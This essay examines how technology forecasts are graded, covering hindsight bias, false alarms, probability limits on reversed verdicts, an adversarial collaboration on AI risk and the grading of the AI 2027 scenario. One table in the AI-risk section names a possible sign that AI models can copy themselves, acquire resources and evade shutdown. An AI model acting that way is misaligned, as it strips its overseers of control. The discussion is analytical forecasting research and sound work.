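Graders who agree to count a prediction can still disagree about what it means. Heinlein wrote that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb marked this right. A reader objected that autopilots are not a central computer flying every plane, and Arb's data collector agreed and changed the mark to ambiguous. The reader replied that the prediction was simply wrong. Heinlein also wrote in 1949 that travel between planets was "yours when you pay for it". Arb read this as a forecast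 of commercial trips, which haven't happened. The same reader took it as a conditional claim that money was the only obstacle.

Most of the predictions had no date either. For those, Arb generally used the average time horizon of the writer's dated predictions, so the grader supplied part of the claim.

People can agree on a score and still reach different verdicts. Karnofsky describes a 2002 paper that judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident, because he took them to be 90 to 95 percent sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky thinks 45 percent is decent for interesting predictions about a distant future. They can both be right, because Muehlhauser is judging how sure the forecasters were and Karnofsky is judging how often they were right.

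Karnofsky's more general conclusion is harder to defend. As he admits, there is no agreed score that a sensible person should reach on open-ended predictions. Anyone can also raise their score by predicting safe things. By Luu's account, the economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Winning those bets takes good judgment, but it doesn't help anyone foresee a dramatic change.

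Using a language model as the grader does not remove the problem. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model find and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions it found matched ones in Arb's list, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb, although Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model closer to Arb. Its marks were generally harsher. An earlier model had found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. The total used to calculate a percentage therefore depended on how the reader split up the sentences.

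### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil gave his own predictions 102 out of 108 (94 percent) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86 percent) on another. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions about 2009 that Kurzweil had made in a 1999 book, using a five-point scale from true to false. Among nine volunteers who answered Armstrong's call, 42 percent of the marks were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through another website, the figures were 30 and 57 percent.

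Part of the gap comes from how graders count predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, though the second half was very easy to get right. That gives one right out of two, while a grader who treats the sentence as a single prediction would count none right out of one.

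Another possibility, raised in the discussion under Armstrong's results, is that the volunteers didn't know how far some technologies had spread. Kurzweil may also overestimate how far they have spread. Somebody could test this by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many change their marks.

In a later exercise, volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52 percent were flatly false, and that false and weakly false outnumbered true and weakly true by almost three to one. Luu objects that this adds up all the volunteers' grades, although they chose which predictions to grade. Luu prefers to average the grades for each prediction, which makes only 3 of 105 "true" and 32 "false".

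Luu is right about the skipping, but averaging the volunteers' grades lowers a forecaster's score in a different way. If three volunteers call a prediction true and one calls it false, the average is "weakly true". An average reaches either end of the scale only when nearly everyone agrees. But averaging should remove clear misses as well as clear hits, and ten times as many clear misses as clear hits remained. Nobody but Kurzweil has produced a figure close to 86 percent.

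### A record with the wording fixed in advance

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, avoids some of these problems. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as originally worded. Of the predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 69 have been graded: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count, and 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

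The choice of scoring rule mattered most in the latest batch. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the score is 20 percent if partial hits count for nothing and 45 percent if each counts as half. The team grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". It also publishes a reason for each grade, so outsiders can dispute individual grades.

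Two of the misses look better now. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It recorded a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend over a billion dollars training a single model, which also happened late. The team still counts both as misses, which seems right because each prediction had a one-year deadline.

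### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

The graders discussed so far disagreed about the rules. Psychologists have also found that people struggle to judge fairly once they know what happened, whatever rules they use.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short descriptions of real events, each with four possible outcomes. One described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who weren't told who won gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent, though Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the same facts. A third group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory a 38 percent chance, compared with 21 percent among students who weren't told the outcome.

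Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind and found hindsight bias in all of them. People thought an outcome more likely when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought had mattered. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, after a verdict on a technology reverses, the evidence for the new verdict can seem to have been decisive all along, and the people who gave the old one can look careless.

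In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The difference shrank only to 9.2 points, and the change was too small to rule out chance. Students who had to guess how uninformed students had answered did little better, with a difference of 8.7 points.

Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found a difference of 11 points, almost exactly the original figure. But when participants who had judged in hindsight were then asked to judge as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates fell from 59 to 49 percent, so they could apparently correct themselves better than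 Fischhoff's students had.

Knowing the outcome doesn't always make it look inevitable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards than before, but their memories of their own expectations moved about 7 points towards what had happened. That is a good reason to rely on what people wrote at the time rather than what they later say they thought.

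Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which makes people misremember or misjudge the odds. A judge with outcome bias can know the odds and still mark somebody down for bad luck. In the bypass experiment described earlier, for example, everybody knew the risk. Baron and Hershey ran five studies in 1988, using medical decisions and gambles, and the participants understood that they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. In the gambles, they even thought better of somebody's reasoning when the option that person had rejected would have lost.

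These biases could subtly affect how people grade futurists. Asimov predicted in 1964 that people would use the screen of a phone to read documents and passages from books. This sounds obvious to anyone who owns a smartphone, so a grader with hindsight bias will rate such successes as easier than they were, and may call a forecaster's hits boring, as Luu does with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's hits may really have been boring. A grader can find out by checking what other people predicted in the same year, because a prediction that most of them rejected was not obvious.

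### "Almost right" and "only late"

Forecasters have biases of their own. Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about two decades, and went back to those whose predictions had failed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes how they defended themselves. Some said that the conditions they had assumed did not hold, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said they had been almost right, or that only the timing was off. Some argued that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating the danger was better than underestimating it.

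Any of these explanations can be true. Experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, in which voters chose to stay by only 50.6 percent to 49.4. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep its power could point to the failed coup of August 1991 and say that better plotters would have succeeded. That claim is harder to check, because no one can observe what better plotters would have done.

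The defence made Tetlock suspicious because experts used it in only one direction. If Quebec almost left, then everybody who predicted it would stay was almost wrong, but experts who had been right seldom said so.

"Almost right" is therefore a legitimate defence when the forecaster would accept it from an opponent and something measurable, such as a vote count, was close. The prediction was still wrong, but the close result can show that the forecaster's confidence was reasonable. For example, giving Quebec a 45 percent chance of leaving Canada was defensible, but giving it 95 percent was still overconfident.

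The timing defence depends on how large the error was relative to the length of the forecast. Someone who said in 2018 that a thing would happen within a year was wrong by a factor of four if it happened in 2022. A 1992 forecast that something would take thirty years was off by only two years if it happened in 2024. The defence also requires the event to have happened. Until then, "only late" is another prediction and should come with a new deadline. A forecaster who keeps moving the date has to count each missed date as a miss.

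Some of Kurzweil's predictions pass this test. In about 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that glasses with live captions and usable translation apps, which Kurzweil had predicted in 1999, had only recently become real. The prediction about captions was only late, but computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, which he had predicted for 2019, were not in prospect.

How much a delay matters depends on what people wanted the forecast for. A government preparing for a danger might be glad of a warning that predicted it five years too early, while an investor who borrowed money because of the same warning could be bankrupt before the predicted event happened. People who grade AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, also have to decide how much it matters if events come late.

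### Warnings that stayed wrong

Leaded petrol is famous because the people who called it safe were wrong for so long. Few people write about verdicts that everyone accepted and that never changed. We therefore can't judge how common reversals are from examples of them.

Suppose experts give 1,000 verdicts on predictions about technology, and 50 of those verdicts later reverse. A writer on the subject finds 40 of the reversals, because they make good stories, and for contrast adds ten verdicts that held. Reversals then make up 80% of the writer's examples but only 5% of all the verdicts, and a reader couldn't discover the difference from the examples alone.

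A similar difficulty arose in the most systematic review of false alarms, which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner carried out for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They examined 88 health and environmental cases in which someone had claimed that governments acted against a danger that didn't exist. They concluded that only four were genuine false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, no government had regulated, or the case was about trading one risk against another.

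This is good evidence that people cry "false alarm" too readily, but much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. Four out of 88 is 4.5 percent, but the 88 came from lists of complaints about regulation, not from a list of all warnings. Some of the other 84 were undecided, so they can't all be counted as correct warnings. The definition also excluded wrong warnings that no government acted on, which may be the most common kind of false alarm.

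A ban can also stop people from being exposed, which gives scientists less chance to discover that the substance was harmless, so a mistaken ban may stay in the "unsettled" group forever. In addition, the agency's project set out to draw lessons for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before the proof of harm is complete. That doesn't make the sorting wrong, but a second team with no stake in the answer should repeat it, ideally including someone who thinks governments regulate too much.

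Some refutations have lasted. In February 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government began vaccinating in October and reached more than 40 million people before it stopped in December, after reports of a rare paralysis among those vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine can't have prevented it, because the virus had not spread beyond the base in the months before vaccinations began, and countries without a vaccination campaign had no epidemic either. The officials may still have been right to worry, given what they knew in March.

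The warning about saccharin followed a Canadian study published in 1977, in which rats that ate very large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. Later research traced the tumours to a process in rats that doesn't occur in people. In 2000 the American government took saccharin off its list of suspected causes of cancer, and that verdict hasn't changed since.

Ehrlich, who lost the bet on metals, had made a much larger prediction in *The Population Bomb* in 1968. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines killed a few million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. His warning was not conditional on inaction, so it was wrong even if new varieties of wheat and rice prevented the disaster, as his defenders sometimes argue. Those varieties may well have saved many lives. A later edition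 changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s", and that prediction failed too.

### What a fair sample would need

To find out how often verdicts reverse, researchers would need a list of predictions fixed before the outcomes were known, such as every prediction about technology in certain newspapers in 1990, or every prediction in an annual report. Then no prediction would be chosen because of what happened to it. Choosing famous people only partly solves this problem. Karnofsky picked the three writers without checking their records, but science fiction writers whose ideas aged badly may be less likely to stay famous. Luu also added some successful forecasters from memory, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison.

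The researchers would then write out the event, size, horizon and conditions of each prediction and decide how to treat near misses, all before looking at the results. At least two graders should grade each prediction separately, so that readers can see how often they disagree. Other graders would then grade the same list again, perhaps ten and twenty years later, without seeing the first grades. Only this last step would measure reversals, and the changes it found would have to be compared with the disagreement between graders. If two graders working on the same day disagree about three predictions in ten, as Spicer's model and Arb did, then a change in three out of ten grades after twenty years might only reflect the change of graders.

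Measuring how often verdicts reverse would take at least two systematic gradings of the same predictions, years apart. The State of AI record comes closest to offering a suitable list, because its 69 predictions have fixed wording and new graders could grade them all again. But each prediction had a one-year deadline, and once a deadline has passed, the verdict should reverse only if the first grader misread the evidence. The verdicts that people argue about for decades concern vaguer and larger claims, and nobody kept a list of those. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser searched widely for systematic evidence on how often futurists' predictions come true, and found little.

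## How much do quiet years prove, and how often should a sound verdict reverse?

Nobody has counted how often verdicts on technology reverse, but probability theory limits how often they should. It also shows how much each year without the predicted harm should lower our confidence in a warning, which is often less than the warning's critics suppose.

### Five quiet years

A likelihood ratio shows how far evidence should move a credence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of two heads. The odds before the toss were 1 to 1, and multiplying them by the ratio gives 2 to 1, or a credence of two thirds that the coin has two heads.

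Suppose an engineer gives some catastrophe a 10 percent chance of happening in the next 20 years, with the same chance in every year, and an economist gives it 0.1 percent. Five years pass and nothing happens. The engineer's forecast implied a 97.5 percent chance of five quiet years and the economist's implied 99.975 percent, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.025 to 1 in the economist's favour. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now put the chance that the economist is right at 50.6 percent.

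Even 20 quiet years would favour the economist by only 1.11 to 1, which would raise the reader's confidence in the economist's view to 52.6 percent. In the earlier example about Ehrlich's bet, one decade of falling metal prices was stronger evidence, at about 1.6 to 1.

Quiet years are stronger evidence against a bolder forecast. If the engineer had put the chance of catastrophe within those five years at 80 percent, the chance of quiet would have been only 20 percent, and the evidence would now favor the economist by about 5 to 1. So "nothing has happened" can be strong evidence against one warning and almost no evidence against another. A critic who calls a vague warning refuted has to supply the probability and horizon it left out.

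So waiting can hardly ever refute a 10 percent warning. This protects honest forecasters from unfair verdicts, but it also protects anyone who picks 10 percent because it sounds serious and is unlikely to be proved wrong. A longer record is easier to judge. If the engineer had issued 100 unrelated warnings, each with a 2.5 percent chance of coming true within five years, the chance that none would come true would be about 8 percent. On the economist's figures, it would be over 97 percent. If none came true, the record would therefore favour the economist by about 12 to 1.

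The calculation changes if the danger depends on something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose both of them think the catastrophe is impossible until AI systems reach some level of capability, which they expect in ten years. Both then expect the first ten years to be quiet, so the likelihood ratio for those years is 1 to 1, and the quiet is no evidence of which of them is right. Once AI systems reach that level, each quiet year counts for more than in the earlier calculation, because the engineer's 10 percent is spread over half as many years. Five quiet years would then give a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 to 1.

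The engineer has to name the level in advance, though. Someone who raises the level each time AI systems reach it is making a series of new predictions, just like a forecaster who keeps moving a date.

People probably read too much into quiet years. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Their data came from a controlled experiment and from betting and financial markets, not from warnings about technology, but one quiet year is very weak evidence about a 10 percent risk. If the same habit applies here, commentators will also make too little of strong evidence when it arrives.

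### The letter in the desk

A quiet year can make a warning less credible while making the next year more dangerous. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a problem about a lost letter. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80 percent of the time, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. You open the drawers one by one. After each empty drawer, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it that it's in the next drawer?

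It helps to imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them desk drawers and two outside the desk. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, three places are left, and only one of them is in the desk.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The same reasoning applies if the drawers are years. Suppose a biologist gives some harm an 80 percent chance of happening within eight years, with an equal chance in each. After seven quiet years, critics can fairly say that the warning will probably turn out wrong. But the coming year is also the most dangerous so far, because the chance of harm that year is 33 percent, up from 10 percent in the first year. A government that relaxed its precautions because the warning had lost credibility would do so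 when the risk was highest.

None of the 61 students in the original study gave the right numbers, and only 12 saw that the chance for the whole desk falls with each empty drawer while the chance for the next drawer rises. Two mistakes accounted for about two thirds of the answers. Some students left the chance for the whole desk at 80 percent however many drawers were empty. Others left each unopened drawer at 10 percent and subtracted ten points from the desk for every empty one, so after seven empty drawers they gave the desk 10 percent instead of 33. The first mistake resembles staying equally alarmed by a warning however long nothing happens, and the second resembles dismissing a risk too quickly.

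Falk and colleagues then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that people could see the places they couldn't search. A third of a new group of 54 people got the numbers right, but none of them could then solve the same problem when it was about waiting for a late-night bus that might have stopped running. This is discouraging because waiting to see whether a warning comes true resembles waiting for a bus much more than searching a desk.

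The chance for the next drawer rises only because there is a last drawer. *Hope Function*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, points out that the problem resembles a number of forecasting problems, and one reader made a spreadsheet to see what happens when the drawers are not equally likely. How the probability is spread over time can matter a great deal. Suppose the biologist gives no deadline but is 80 percent sure that the danger exists. If it does, the harm has a 10 percent chance of happening each year until it happens. If it doesn't, the harm can't happen. The risk for the first year is 8 percent. After seven quiet years, the biologist should be only 66 percent sure that the danger exists, and the risk for the next year has fallen to 6.6 percent.

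Someone who says the danger grows with every quiet year therefore needs a reason, such as a deadline, and has to accept the verdict when the deadline passes. The increase is also tiny for unlikely harms. After 19 quiet years, the engineer's risk for the next year would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.55 percent.

### A limit on reversals

A consistent judge has degrees of confidence that follow the rules of probability and revises them correctly on new evidence. Such a judge can expect to change their mind, but can't expect to become more or less confident on average. If you give a claim a probability of 0.9 and expect next year's evidence to leave you at 0.7 on average, you should already be at 0.7.

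This limits how often verdicts can reverse. Suppose a judge holds a claim at credence 0.9, and let *x* be the chance that their credence will ever fall to 0.5 or lower. Their credence is at most 0.5 at the moment it falls that far, and in all other cases it ends at no more than 1. The average has to be 0.9, so 0.5*x* + (1 − *x*) must be at least 0.9, and *x* is therefore at most 0.2. In general, the chance that a claim held at credence *q* will ever fall to *r* or below is at most (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*).

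| Credence now | Greatest chance of ever falling to 0.5 | Greatest chance of ever falling to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 44% |

These are upper limits, and the true figures may be much lower. For example, a judge who never learns anything new will never reverse a verdict. But the table shows that out of 100 claims a judge holds at 0.9, as many as 20 could become toss-ups without any carelessness on the judge's part. If 50 did, the judge had almost certainly been too confident.

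The formula also works backwards. If half of all verdicts in some field eventually fall to even odds, then the people who gave them should have assigned them a probability of no more than 0.75 on average. Nobody knows what the fraction is for technology.

### How much a judge should move in total

A credence can also swing back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, calculated how much movement to expect, measured as the sum of the squared changes in credence. If a question is eventually settled, a consistent judge who starts at credence *p* should expect a total of exactly *p*(1 − *p*), whatever kind of evidence comes in.

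One of their examples uses two coin tosses. The credence that both will land heads starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0 and stays there, so its squared changes total 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 0.5 and then moves to either 0 or 1, so its squared changes total 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

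This always works because a consistent judge's next credence, *p*′, equals their current credence, *p*, on average. The average of (*p*′ − *p*)² is therefore the average of *p*′² minus *p*², which is also the average drop in *p*(1 − *p*). That product, which measures uncertainty, is highest at even odds and zero when the judge is sure. On average, then, a consistent judge changes their mind only as much as their uncertainty falls. If the question is never settled, the expected total of the squared changes is smaller because some uncertainty remains.

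If a judge's credence in a warning goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.1, then back to 0.9, the squared changes are 0.16, 0.64 and 0.64. They total 1.44, nearly six times the 0.25 that the judge should have expected. A single large total could be bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a consistent judge who starts at even odds has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31. The total of 1.44 lies between the two. If the warning is then proved false, the last step from 0.9 to 0 brings the total to 2.25, above the proved limit of 2.07.

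Judges who revise their views too little are much harder to detect. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each day has a small chance of one. If he makes none, an observer who starts at even odds becomes slightly more confident each day and is certain by the end, yet the squares of those daily changes add up to almost nothing. Quiet years produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from that sum whether someone who grew steadily less worried about a risk had good reasons.

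Real forecasters usually revise their predictions too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by over three thousand people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and found about 20 percent more movement than consistency allows on average. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount once the researchers had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Brown and Chan (2025, *How Much Can I Make?*) found that in a nationally representative survey, people's expectations about their own wages moved more than five times as much as they should have. Overreacting to news would produce this pattern, and so would forgetting earlier information.

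These limits don't apply directly to public opinion. Suppose one commentator has always given a warning a probability of 0.9 and another has always given it 0.1. If newspapers quote the first in 2023, the second in 2025 and the first again in 2026, public opinion will seem to reverse twice, although neither commentator has changed their mind. The limits also assume that the question stays the same, so they don't cover reversals in which people have swapped one claim for another.

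They don't cover estimates of quantities either. A judge's estimate of how many jobs AI will destroy can swing widely without any inconsistency, because there is no fixed scale from 0 to 1 to measure the swings against. A perfectly consistent judge can also have a mistaken picture of the world, in which case their 0.9 verdicts may reverse much more often than the table allows.

### Signs that separate rival views

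If quiet years can barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 0.1 percent one, people who disagree about a distant catastrophe need something else to watch, such as early signs. These are observable events that should come before the predicted harm if the prediction is right. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such signs for AI by having people who disagreed about its risks work together, a method called adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024.

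Researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate was 25 percent at the start, and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent. After eight weeks of reading, argument and video calls, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. The typical sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

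Waiting won't settle this disagreement soon. If the concerned group spread its 20 percent probability evenly over the years to 2100, three quiet years would favour the sceptics by only about 1.008 to 1.

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible signs. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The table compares four of these events to show what makes a sign useful. Each likelihood ratio is one group's median divided by the other's, and shows whose forecasts the result would favour.

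| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for the concerned | 1.3 to 1 for the sceptics |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for the concerned | 4.5 to 1 for the sceptics |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem (making AI systems do what people intend) | 5% | 5% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
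| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.2 to 1 for the sceptics |

A good sign has to matter to the harm itself, and rival groups have to give it different probabilities. Testing rules fail the first requirement. Either result would clearly favour one group's forecasts, but the typical member of each group said that such rules would not change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe at all. The result would show who understands American politics better. A solution to the alignment problem does matter to the harm, since it would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25 to 2 percent. But both groups thought it equally unlikely, so it can't show which of them understood the world better.

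The conclusion about copying and evading shutdown comes closest to meeting both requirements. It would have to come from METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or from a similar project. If the testers reached that conclusion by the end of 2030, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If they didn't, the concerned group's median would fall from 25 to about 23 percent. Either way, the medians would still be more than 20 points apart. By the researchers' measure, which compares pairs of individuals, the answer should close about 5 percent of the typical gap.

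The sceptics could not consistently have promised to move their estimates much further. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts a probability at 0.1 percent can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever putting it above 1 percent. This is the limit on reversals applied to a rising credence, since 0.1 percent divided by 1 percent is 10 percent.

Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with medians of 88 and 90 percent, so neither was waiting for impressive progress. On a question about AI solving new mathematical problems, the sceptics gave a probability of 20 percent and the concerned group gave 10, and a yes would have made little difference to either group's view of the risk. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median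 date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. This may be why another of the better signs was about speed. It was a hundredfold drop, within one month, in the computing power needed to match the best results in a major field of AI.

All these numbers may be unreliable, partly because people may not know how they would react to a sign. After the concerned group spent about ten minutes considering the possibility that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, its median forecast of a catastrophe if that happened rose to 37 percent. When its members thought about a version of the same question for about an hour, the median was 17 percent, lower than their starting forecast. Some members also lowered their forecasts during the project because governments had begun to take AI seriously, although the group had mostly expected new policies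 to make little difference. With 11 people in each group, one or two changes of mind can shift a median noticeably.

People can also disagree about whether a sign has appeared. One sceptic objected that AI models might only barely have the three abilities, and that humans would then probably strengthen their safeguards. "Evade" could describe a program that leaves spare copies on rented servers or one that breaks into secure computers and resists a determined government. If testers report the weaker form, people worried about AI may consider the question settled, while sceptics say that nothing important has happened.

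Most of the questions run until 2030, and before then they can resolve only as yes. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks how far we should trust a group about 2100 if it proves mostly right about 2030. Axelrod's objection to Tetlock applies here too, because success on one question justifies trust on another only if both require the same knowledge. A group that was right about 2030 would deserve much more additional trust about how fast AI develops than about whether AI could kill everyone, which few of the questions test.

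## Have forecasts of fast AI progress been vindicated?

Most of those questions run until 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, included predictions that people could check within months. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In mid-2025, AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but are unreliable and not widely used. Later that year, OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever. In 2027, AI takes over all of the company's coding and, within the year, becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything.

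In a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, its writers said that 2027 had been their most likely single year for superintelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might, for example, give superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an 80 percent chance of some other year, and the median falls in 2029. Readers who took the title to mean that superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of 2027 misread the forecast, though a title with a year in it invites that reading.

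### Refuted in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

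Sacks argued that if a rapid take-off were under way, the leading model would be improving itself and leaving the others behind. Instead, the best models performed about equally well, their makers kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things.

Those observations were fair, but they were weak evidence against AI 2027. The scenario placed the take-off two years later, put OpenBrain's rivals only three to nine months behind, and predicted unreliable agents for that summer. Anyone who believed it should have expected most of what Sacks saw, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 to 1.

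There was better evidence that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5. Most of the AI safety researchers and advocates interviewed for Obsolete that year also said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later. In August 2025, it was reasonable to conclude that progress was somewhat slower than the scenario, but not that the scenario was wrong.

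### Sixty-five percent of the predicted pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI's did so in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

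Other measures did better. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and computing power mostly grew on pace. AI's contribution to AI research was behind, mainly because the authors concluded that they had overestimated its level at the start of 2025. Their averages across categories ranged from 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, and they settled on roughly 65. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace.

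The grade depends on how one averages. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The forecasters think this is a worse method, but neither is absurd. The grade can also depend on which version of a forecast is used. METR's "time horizon" is the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Progress on it was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. A grader who holds forecasters to what they published would use 0.66.

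A note added in July put the overall pace at about 75 percent, based on newer data. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

Their own forecasts were getting shorter too. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They forecast when AI will reach a milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, they moved again, to November 2027 and January 2030 respectively.

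### Five months ahead, by another measure

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if a new estimate by METR was right, AI was now speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Anyone who had followed the grades would conclude that AI progress had been behind the forecast in August and was ahead of it by November.

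This change is partly due to a different measure. The earlier grades combined benchmarks, revenue, valuations, computing power and more to measure how far AI had come since April 2025. The November figure measures only how much AI is now speeding up AI progress. Overall progress can be behind the forecast while that speedup is ahead of it, so the August grade and the November finding may both be right.

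Even so, AI's help to researchers had been one of the measures that lagged in February, and by November the authors had strong reasons to think it was ahead. They now derive a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's work. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

Raising a credence of 4 percent to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to 1. METR's estimate is probably not that strong by itself, because METR would not be surprised if the speed-up from all causes were only 1.3 times. But the authors may never have trusted their model completely, in which case they needed less evidence to give it up. They also had other evidence pointing the same way, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing.

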